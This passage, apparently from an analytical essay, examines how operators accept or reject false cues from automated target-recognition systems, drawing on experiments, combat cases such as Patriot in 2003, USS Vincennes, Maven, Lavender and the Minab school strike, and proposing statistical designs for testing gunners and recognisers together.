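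This is good evidence for one part of the critics' case, that operators reject a smaller share of false cues as the recogniser gets stricter. This can happen even if nobody becomes complacent, because a stricter recogniser removes the mistakes that are easy to spot and leaves the hard ones. But the effect was far too small to cancel the improvement. The stricter threshold cuts the algorithm's false matches about a hundredfold, while the rate at which volunteers accept them rises about two and a half times, so together they would let through about one-fortieth as many as before. An army that kept using the old acceptance rate would, however, predict less than half of the wrong engagements that remained.

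Edakoth and colleagues also found that volunteers accepted nearly twice the share of false matches from one algorithm as from another, although the algorithms were similarly accurate. A programme that replaced its recogniser with a similarly accurate one could therefore nearly double its wrong engagements with the same operators.

Because the volunteers were cautious, they recognised only 67% of the true matches, whereas the operator in the thousand-object example accepts 95% of true cues. Edakoth and colleagues chose true matches with low scores and false ones with high scores, so both results are worse than they would be for an average pair. Still, a gunner who performed like these volunteers would discard a third of the targets that the recogniser had found.

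People have a natural ability to recognise faces that they don't have for vehicles. Tests on military imagery give mixed results on how far human and machine errors overlap. Ratches and colleagues found in the 1990s that people and algorithms did not confuse the same vehicles. In the radar study, the observers found the launcher in every open-ground image in which the software had missed all the vehicles, so the software's failures were easy for people to correct on open ground, but often not among scattered trees and bushes.

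### Trust in an aid that is usually right

Operators may also check less carefully when wrong cues are rare, though most of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People seem to be reminded that an aid can be wrong when its accuracy occasionally drops.

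In experiments published in 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who saw an aid make mistakes came to distrust it, even if it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted. An army that explains its recogniser's weaknesses to gunners could therefore make them more tolerant of those weaknesses.

Telling operators how often the aid is right seems to help. In a simulated combat task, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found in 2009 that people relied more appropriately on an aid for telling friend from foe when they knew how reliable it was.

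Briefing a crew on how many of a gun sight's cues are correct is hard, because that share falls where targets are rarer. A useful briefing would need to give the figure for the place where the crew is about to fight, which the army may not know.

### Targets that the recogniser does not mark

Even a correct cue can do harm by drawing attention away from everything else, which researchers call attentional tunnelling. A 2001 study by Yeh and Wickens tested cues in augmented reality, which overlays graphics on the user's view. The cues helped people detect the marked targets but made them more likely to miss unexpected ones, even when these were more important. Some studies have found that software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans leads doctors to stop searching too early, especially when disease is rare.

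If the boxes narrow the crew's search, an aided crew is less likely than an unaided one to find a target that the recogniser misses. That would weaken the argument that a crew can make up for the recogniser's misses by continuing to search for itself. An army would not see this effect in the acceptance rate, which counts only what happens to objects the recogniser has marked.

The US Army has tested soldiers for this effect. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), Gardony and colleagues put 40 male active-duty soldiers in a virtual guard post. In each trial, a soldier walked towards them among civilians, and they had to decide from his camouflage pattern whether he was friendly or an enemy to shoot. At the same time, they had to report anyone who appeared in the windows of nearby buildings.

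Each participant did the task three times: without an aid, with yellow boxes, and with a soft yellow glow instead. The aid always marked the approaching soldier but did not show which side he was on. It also had a one-in-three chance of marking each civilian, so participants usually saw three or four false marks at a time.

Neither kind of mark had a clear effect on how often participants confused friends with enemies, or on how quickly they first looked at the approaching soldier. With the boxes, they let him come slightly closer before deciding, to an average of 25 metres, compared with 27.7 metres without an aid. They noticed 87.5% of the people in the windows overall, and the marks made no notable difference to this. Participants found the soft glow more frustrating than having no aid, and several said it made their eyes uncomfortable.

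Gardony and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may have missed real attentional tunnelling, which mainly affects things that people don't expect. Someone appeared in a window in about 80% of the trials, always in one of the same four places, so participants knew to expect it. With the soft glow, participants noticed 90% of the people who appeared at random times but only 81% of those whom the program introduced while the participant was looking at the approaching soldier, which was the one hint of tunnelling.

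The experiment didn't test whether soldiers would shoot a civilian whom the software had falsely marked, because the researchers told participants to ignore those marks and the two response buttons applied only to the soldier in camouflage. But when participants were unsure about that soldier, they leaned towards seeing an enemy. They took 31% of the friendly soldiers for enemies and 15% of the enemies for friends. The difference came from the trials in which the researchers had blended the two camouflage patterns to make them ambiguous. Gunners with the same leaning would be worst at rejecting false cues on objects that they couldn't see clearly.

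### What students at screens can show about trained crews

Experiments with students and volunteers are useful for revealing limits that training is unlikely to remove. If two objects look the same in an image, a trained gunner can't tell them apart from that image alone either. These experiments can also compare two displays or two recognisers under identical conditions, which is hard to do in the field. They are much less useful for estimating how often a particular crew would accept a false cue.

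One reason volunteers miss wrong cues is that they have little motive to check. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found automation bias with studies that didn't. Many of those that found it recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that suited their expertise, and three others that gave experts realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it. This comparison can't separate the effect of expertise from the effects of motivation and task difficulty, but it suggests that results from volunteers may overstate automation bias in trained crews.

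The cadets fit this pattern, since they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But they were identifying aircraft in a survey, which carries no risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, and gunners differ from survey participants in all three. Accountability should make gunners more careful, while fear and time pressure could make them less so.

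Short experiments may also make operators look better than they would be in service. The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes, and each cadet saw wrong AI advice only about once in the easier rounds. That is enough to estimate an average for 236 people, but not to find the few who accept nearly everything. Nobody had time to become complacent, either. The radar observers worked for about an hour and a half and saw 60 images in which every box was wrong, so they had constant reminders to be careful.

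These estimates could therefore overstate the acceptance rate among trained crews who know that a wrong shot may kill someone, or understate it among crews who have spent months with a recogniser that is almost always right.

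## What happened when operators relied on recognition systems in combat

Experiments can measure how often people accept wrong advice, but not whether a crew in combat has a real chance to reject it. To have that chance, the crew needs time to look, information besides the machine's output, and the authority to say no. In the best-documented combat cases, people nearly always had the authority, and were more likely to lack information that the machine had not already used.

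The software varied a great deal between these cases, and so did what people had to approve:

| Case | What classified the target | What people had to approve | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and a British Tornado, 2003 | Rules that engineers had programmed | One radar track | About a minute to decide |
| Patriot and a US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Programmed rules | One radar track, though nobody realised that they were approving it | Unclear |
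| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The crew, using radar and transponder data | One radar track | Under four minutes |
| Lavender in Gaza, from 2023 | A learned model, according to Israeli sources | A list of names | 20 seconds per name, according to one source |
| School in Minab, Iran, 2026 | An old entry in an intelligence database | A list of sites | Minutes for list preparation that used to take hours |

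Lavender is the only system in these cases that reportedly used machine learning to classify targets, and the evidence about it comes from anonymous sources. The cases are therefore better evidence about operators than about neural networks.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at those it classifies as hostile. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

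*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because its rules handled ambiguous tracks badly, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. But in 1991 Patriot had to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for step-by-step human control. Hawley thinks the Army came out of that war complacent and too trusting of automatic mode.

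Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They sent an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. When no reply came, they fired in self-defence.

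The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, which presumably includes the interceptor's flight. Waiting might have saved the Tornado, because Patriot would probably have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on recognising generic threats and covered too little about identifying false alarms.

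The crew also had little independent information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The transponder check was not independent either, because Patriot's classification rules already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The inquiry thought the Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power without warning the aircrew, in which case the same fault would have contributed to both the software's misclassification and the Patriot crew's failure to catch it.

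The Ministry of Defence lists the classification rules among the contributory factors. Engineers had made the rules broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed the transponder for the misidentification. Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and were not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

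The crew's authority to hold fire could not have justified the broad rules, because their training and equipment made them likely to agree with whatever the rules produced.

### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before it fired again. Hawley explains that they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Patriot could still classify a track as hostile, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

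On 2 April 2003, radar interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker detected no ballistic missile when it switched on, but it detected a Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, and the interceptor killed him.

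The commanders had added a human step between the classification and the launch, but nobody used it to decide whether to engage. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and a product of hindsight. The case fits Elish's argument about blame well, because the procedure relied on a person to remember how an ambiguous order would interact with the software.

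The Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to people with a wider view of the airspace, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask for permission. He thinks the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. The batteries fired no more missiles in that war, and similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

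The Army also changed its training. Major General Michael Vane, then chief of air defence artillery, worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Crews now train on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. The Army has also added oversight of engagement decisions and accepted that Patriot can be wrong, which Hawley considers the most important change.

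Hawley doesn't think this has solved the problem. Training is not much longer than before, and operators still leave their jobs before they become proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occur in operational tests of software upgrades, especially when a test departs from its script. An army that wants to rely on its operators can therefore get useful evidence by surprising them in tests. But Hawley is no longer sure what would count as adequate training for someone who supervises such a system.

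### The Vincennes and a climbing airliner

Fifteen years earlier, the crew of an American warship had shot down an airliner even though the ship's data about the plane were largely correct. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

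The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft by radar and displayed data about it, but the crew had to work out what it was. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members told Captain Will Rogers that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and later that it was descending towards the ship. One operator had reported a military code, possibly because his equipment was still reading signals from the airport after the airliner had left. Someone also warned Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

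Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings during that time. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers had acted prudently on what he had heard. The inquiry attributed the crew's mistakes to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it.

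This is a reason not to blame automation for every such disaster. The crew's identification was less accurate than the data they had, and software that checked whether the aircraft was climbing might have corrected them. But the ship's large displays made their job harder because they showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude. The crew had to read the altitude as a number on a smaller screen and compare readings over time.

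The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same airliner and correctly judged that it was no threat, partly because of its course and lack of radar emissions. However, he had no authority over the missiles on the Vincennes.

### What Project Maven's accuracy figures leave out

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video using learned recognition. Its main product today, Palantir's Maven Smart System, also combines over 150 sources of data, and staff use it to plan and coordinate strikes. Users might therefore do very different kinds of review, from checking a box around a truck to approving an entry on a long list of targets.

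The best-known comparison of people with Maven concerns the first kind. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Katrina Manson reported the same figures for Bloomberg in 2024, comparing Maven with soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps at identifying tanks. She also reported that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow.

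These figures suggest that people could help, but they don't show how many of Maven's mistakes people would catch. If both looked at the same images, the software got about 40% of them wrong and the people got about 16% wrong. Both would be wrong on about 6% of the images if their errors were unrelated, but on about 16% if the software also got wrong every image that the people did. The figures also omit false alarms and may not describe the current software.

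Maven also changes how much attention each target can get. A 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The Corps needed about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. If the number of targets were the same, each person would handle about 100 times as many. That is harmless if the software only saves paperwork, but dangerous if people spend less time questioning whether a target is valid.

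### Lavender, the Gospel and the 20-second check

A gunner facing an armed vehicle may have only seconds to decide, but an officer approving a list of targets usually has more time because the danger is less immediate. How carefully Israeli officers use that time when reviewing targets in Gaza is disputed. The journalist Yuval Abraham's two investigations in +972 Magazine and Local Call, published in November 2023 and April 2024, relied largely on anonymous Israeli intelligence sources. According to these sources, software called the Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and a machine-learning system called Lavender marks people as suspected militants.

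The sources alleged that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. After checking several hundred names by hand and finding that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, the army let officers adopt the results without examining the intelligence behind each one. One source said he spent 20 seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. He thought he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

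If reviewers asked only whether the target was male, they could remove women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not men. The sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name. If the 90% figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 names on the list would have been wrong.

Spending 20 seconds on each name was also a choice about staffing and priorities. At that rate, one officer would need about 206 hours to review 37,000 names. Ten officers could spend five minutes on each name and finish in about eight working weeks, though some militants would have moved by then. The extra time would help only if the officers also had the underlying intelligence and permission to use it.

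The Israeli military denies this account. It has said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It has also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and its own directives. No public inquiry has established how long analysts take to verify a target.

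There is less evidence on the Gospel. A source told Abraham that staff worked as if in a factory and had no time to look deeply into each target, but Abraham's report didn't say how many seconds each review took. The military has described its aim as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Such a match would be reassuring only if the person had worked independently, because someone who copied the machine would also match it.

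### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what has emerged comes from anonymous officials. As of 23 October, AI's role in the strike remained unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

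None of these accounts establishes that recognition software mistook an image of the school for a military building. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the military's main intelligence database still listed it as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that the school was separated from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

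Staff fed the site into Maven with its old classification, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. With Maven, much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes instead of hours. The site then went through further human reviews. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the classification unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones.

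Bloomberg and Palantir give different accounts of why nobody stopped the strike. Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Officials could not explain why staff expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

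*US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) cites a CNN report that Pentagon targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as outdated and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and left many fixed sites largely unverified.

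Both accounts could be true if different people saw different screens. If the staff saw no warning, they lacked information and wrongly took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean the record was sound. If commanders did see one and went ahead, they had the information and the authority to stop but chose to act quickly instead.

The published evidence therefore supports only a limited claim about AI. Officials involved in the inquiry say some staff trusted Maven to do a check that its maker says was not its responsibility, but it is unclear whether this changed the outcome. Such a failure would also differ from the automation bias in most of the experiments, where people followed a wrong recommendation that they could compare with an image.

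The site did not get an independent review from Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, which had shrunk from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials don't know whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

The military has since strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets and made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). The software can now reassess underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian, though it can't correct the main databases. This should help with stale records, because software can compare thousands of them faster than people can. But staff now have more reason to expect a warning from Maven, so they may be even less likely to question a bad record it doesn't flag.

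Operators can still misidentify a target when they have more time and less software. In August 2021, American drone crews in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours before a strike on it killed ten civilians. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias, among other causes. The crews used the time to collect more evidence for what they already believed.

### Engagements that operators stopped

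The best-known person to reject a machine's false alarm is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre in September 1983. Satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and ground radars did not confirm an attack. He was checking a warning rather than choosing a target, but unlike the Tornado's attackers, he had a second sensor and a good idea of what a real attack would look like.

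Even this case stayed secret until the 1990s, and Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook during the alarm. Ordinary refusals are much less likely to become known. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, but does not say who or what prevented the shots.

A possible example from 2003 shows how hard such cases are to interpret. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that a Patriot system labelled an American F-16 as hostile on 25 March, three days after the Tornado's last mission, but that no missile was fired. The report doesn't credit the crew with preventing a launch. Central Command announced at around the same time that an F-16 had fired on a Patriot radar. If this was the same incident, the pilot may have ended it before the crew made any decision.

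Militaries have little reason to record decisions not to fire. An attack on the wrong target leaves wreckage and bodies, and usually leads to an inquiry. If a gunner decides that the object marked by the system is a tractor and holds fire, nobody may ever find out whether it was one. The crew may also prefer not to report how close they came to firing, and their commanders may classify the report if they do.

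Accident files therefore badly understate how often crews catch a system's errors. If crews saw 100 false cues and rejected 98, the two they accepted would lead to inquiries, and the files would include only crews who followed the machine.

The Patriot figures also leave out how often the system misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire, so they don't give an acceptance rate. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements in the 2003 war, which makes 18% of them wrong. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the war, so even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000.

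Maven's new checks may produce better records. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the checks had already caught some anomalies in the intelligence on targets. This may have prevented mistaken strikes, but the person gave no number, and nobody has said how many bad entries the checks missed.

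## Testing the operator and the recogniser together

Advocates and critics of aided recognition could both accept a third position, that a gunner counts as a safeguard only after testers have measured how the gunner and the recogniser perform together. An army that took this position could still field a recogniser too weak to act alone, but it would need to measure how often gunners reject false cues before it could rely on them to do so in a safety case.

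Test practice has often left that rate out. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observe in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testers have concentrated on the technology's performance and reliability, not on how it fits together with its operators. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance. In the earlier example of bushes and tractors, the software improved without making the weapon safer.

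### Three results from the same scenes

This problem arose in imagery analysis before it arose in gunnery. In 2001 Eckstein and Irvine described a demonstration called Aided Target Acquisition Perception Testing, which produced procedures for comparing analysts who had recognition software with analysts who did not. Their main requirement was that a test isolate the software's effect from other influences on an analyst's performance. The demonstration was meant to validate the method, so it is useful as a model of test design but not as a source of error rates.

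For a gun sight, the same principle calls for three results from one set of scenes: the crew without the aid, the recogniser without a crew, and the two together. Suppose that the scenes contain 100 targets and 1,000 non-targets. This invented table shows three ways the joint test could turn out:

| Who decides | Targets engaged | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Crew without the aid | 60 | 4 |
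| Recogniser alone | 90 | 50 |
| Aided crew, outcome A | 88 | 47 |
| Aided crew, outcome B | 86 | 10 |
| Aided crew, outcome C | 86 | 1 |

In outcome A, the aid seems to have helped a great deal, because the crew engages 88 targets instead of 60, but the recogniser's own result shows that the crew is copying it. In outcome B, the crew stops 40 of the recogniser's 50 wrong engagements, but the ten that remain are more than the four the unaided crew made. The aided crew engages more targets, but 10% of its shots are wrong instead of 6%. Only outcome C supports the claim that the gunner makes this recogniser acceptable.

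Gunners shouldn't see the same scene twice, since they may remember where the tank was. Testers can divide the scenes into two sets and the gunners into two groups. One group works through the first set with the aid and the second without it, and the other group does the reverse. Every scene then has an aided and an unaided result, from different people. Half of each group should start with the aid, so that practice and tiredness don't favour either result. This design avoids the mismatched comparison in the Air Force's missile-launcher experiment.

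A simple test combines two levels of visibility with two levels of workload, giving four conditions. Testers can use haze or darkness to reduce visibility. To increase the workload, they can shorten the time for each decision, add radio traffic, or run the test after a night without sleep. They need to test all four conditions because a gunner who can cope with poor visibility or a heavy workload alone may not cope with both at once.

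Testers can do most of this in a simulator that replays recorded imagery, but they should do some of it in a real vehicle, because a simulator leaves out much of what gunners use to reject a cue, such as the view through an open hatch.

### What testers should record

Testers should log each cue separately, because a single acceptance rate for the whole test would hide the most useful information. Each entry should include the type of object under the cue, the recogniser's score, the gunner's decision, how long the decision took, and whatever else the gunner checked. Testers also need to log shots at objects the recogniser didn't mark, which count as wrong engagements but don't appear in any acceptance rate.

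If $N_k$ is the number of non-targets of type $k$, $p_k$ the share of them that the recogniser marks and $a_k$ the share of those cues that gunners accept, then the expected number of wrong engagements on marked objects is

$$W = \sum_k N_k\, p_k\, a_k$$

Keeping the types separate lets an army make a reasonable forecast of wrong engagements when the software changes. In the earlier example, wrecked vehicles accounted for 12 wrong engagements. If engineers retrain the software so that it marks 10% of wrecks instead of 80%, the formula predicts about 1.5. The actual number may be higher, because the wrecks the software still marks may be the ones that look most like working tanks, and gunners may accept a larger share of them. Testers should therefore check a sample of the new cues.

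### Planting false cues

A good recogniser produces few false cues, so testers have to plant some. The best source is the recogniser's own mistakes on other recordings from similar terrain. If testers drew boxes around random bushes instead, gunners would reject them at a glance, and the measured acceptance rate for false cues would be far too low. Testers should also delete some correct cues to find out whether crews still notice targets that the software hasn't marked.

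Airports have used threat-image projection for decades. An X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that they have flagged or missed an artificial threat. The software records each screener's results, so managers get data from ordinary shifts, with tired screeners and a queue, which a short laboratory test can't provide.

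An army can't copy threat-image projection directly. A screener who falls for a planted image causes a bag search, but a gunner who falls for a planted cue on a loaded weapon fires at a real place. Planted cues therefore belong in simulators and in exercises with the gun made safe. The method would also need a different focus, because it mainly measures whether screeners notice dangerous objects and the army most needs to know whether gunners reject harmless ones.

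Planting false cues also changes the performance being measured, because people look harder for things they often find. In a laboratory search task modelled on baggage screening, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Gunners who see a false cue every minute will probably check more carefully than gunners who see one a week. A test meant to predict performance in service therefore needs a realistic mixture of right and wrong cues, even though this makes it slower.

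The distortion is useful in training, because regularly planting cues in exercises might keep gunners checking the aid's cues. Too many planted cues, though, would teach them to switch the aid off.

### What the joint test costs

The reduction from about 3,000 clean trials to about 60 depends on gunners accepting at most 2% of false cues. Showing that they do takes about 150 false cues with none accepted, if each decision is independent.

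The decisions aren't independent, because each gunner makes several. A careless gunner tends to accept more than one false cue, so 12 decisions by one person are less informative than 12 by different people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of trials by a design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of false cues per gunner, and $\rho$ is the correlation between decisions by the same gunner. With 12 false cues per gunner and a correlation of 0.1, $D$ is 2.1. The army then needs about 315 false cues (150 × 2.1) for each condition, which takes 27 gunners, and about 1,260 false cues over the four conditions.

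| | Aided system | Automatic system |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser trials per condition | 60 | 3,000 |
| False cues shown to gunners per condition | 315 | None |
| Total over four conditions | 1,500 | 12,000 |

On these assumptions, the joint test is one-eighth as long as the test of an automatic system. The critics' claim that the burden only moves to the operator would then be badly wrong.

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. If it were 0.3, the gunners would have to see about 2,580 false cues. The army could reduce that number by using more gunners. With four cues each, even a correlation of 0.3 would require only about 1,140 false cues, but 72 gunners. The table also slightly understates the data needed to support both parts of the claim together. If testers are 95% confident in each limit, one for the recogniser and one for the gunners, they can guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold.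 Restoring 95% overall would raise the total from 1,500 to about 1,850.

The test would also be hard to pass. Gunners whose true rate of accepting false cues was one in 200, a quarter of the rate the requirement allows, would still fail about half the time if the test allowed no mistakes. An army that allowed a few mistakes would need a longer test.

The test takes fairly little of the gunners' time. If nine cues in ten are right, as they might be with a good recogniser, each gunner has to judge 480 cues to see 12 false ones in each condition. At 30 seconds per cue, that takes four hours per gunner, or 108 hours for all 27.

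The joint test could need much more imagery. A recogniser that marks 5% of non-targets has to examine 25,200 of them to produce 1,260 different false cues, more than twice the number in the automatic system's test. Showing each cue to about two gunners would reduce this to roughly 12,000, the same number as for the automatic system, but a cue that fools one gunner is likely to fool the next, which adds another correlation. So the joint test saves on imagery only if the army can get realistic false cues without collecting every scene they came from. It could park tractors and wrecks on a range and measure how often gunners accept each type of object as a target. It would still need representative scenes to estimate how often those objects turn up and how often the recogniser marks them.

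Updates also reduce the saving. A computer can test a new version of an automatic recogniser on 12,000 stored images overnight, but testing an updated aided system requires gunners again each time, unless the army can show that the old acceptance rates still apply. Stored images become weaker evidence as developers gradually tune the software to them, so both kinds of system eventually need new images.

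The calculation changes most if gunners do badly under pressure. Suppose they accept 20% of false cues when they are busy. The recogniser must then mark no more than 0.5% of non-targets, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 600 clean trials per condition. If the army applies that standard to all four conditions and keeps the same number of gunner trials, the total rises to about 3,660, which is still less than a third of 12,000.

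The engineers save much less than the testers do. Under the bell-curve assumption, a recogniser that finds 90% of targets while marking 0.5% of non-targets needs a sensitivity of about 3.9, and an automatic system could match the joint result with about 4.1. The army would therefore need a recogniser nearly good enough to act alone, even with a hurried gunner checking its output.

### Whether better displays and training would help

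If a joint test shows that gunners accept too many false cues, the army can change the display, the sensors or the people before it abandons the recogniser.

A popular proposal is to display the recogniser's confidence next to each box. In a 2006 flight-simulator study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, pilots used an aid that advised them on how to handle ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continual updates of the aid's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to try something else when their first response wasn't working. This agrees with the finding that people relied more appropriately on a friend-or-foe aid when they knew how reliable it was.

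Confidence scores help only if they are lower when the software is wrong, and neural networks can give very high scores to unfamiliar objects. In the face-matching experiment, volunteers accepted a larger share of the high-scoring false matches than of the lower-scoring ones, even without knowing the scores. Showing them the scores would probably have made them accept even more of the high-scoring false matches. Before relying on confidence scores, testers should check how often gunners accept false cues with high scores.

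A second source of information addresses the harder problem, that the gunner and the recogniser may make the same mistakes. If a second sensor exposed four-fifths of the false cues that gunners would otherwise accept, a 20% acceptance rate would fall to 4%. The support for this remedy comes mostly from individual cases, not controlled experiments. Ground radars helped Petrov to reject a false warning, but the transponder check didn't help the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because it wasn't independent. To help, the second source has to fail on different objects from the first. A daylight camera may show that a warm shape is a tractor, but it may show nothing in fog.

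Delaying the cue is another option. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs in 2021 with volunteers choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, but participants liked them less. A gunner can't wait for the whole cue, because its main benefit is to show where to look. The sight could instead show the box at once and hide the label until the gunner has named the object. This would keep most of the gain in search speed, although the gunner would still know from the box that the software has found something suspicious.

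An army could also license gunners, much as aviation authorities license pilots for particular types of aircraft. Training alone has a mixed record, as the retraining of Patriot crews after 2003 showed. A licence could at least remove the worst performers, and this takes little testing. Suppose each candidate judges 12 false cues and passes by accepting no more than one. A gunner who accepts 2% of false cues on average would pass 98% of the time, and one who accepts 40% would pass 2% of the time. The test is much better at finding reckless gunners than mediocre ones, since a gunner who accepts 20% would still pass about a quarter of the time.

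The licence would have to name the recogniser and its version, because learning one recogniser's errors teaches a gunner little about another's. A gunner who knows that one recogniser mistakes tractors for tanks may not expect a different one to mistake wrecks for tanks.

### What Pentagon test rules ask for

The Pentagon's rules now partly address joint testing. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples, so it fits a typical learned recogniser. It covers AI-enabled systems that the Pentagon buys through its acquisition process, whether or not they are weapons. The manual could therefore cover the recogniser on a headquarters laptop, which might fall outside Directive 3000.09, if an acquisition programme bought it.

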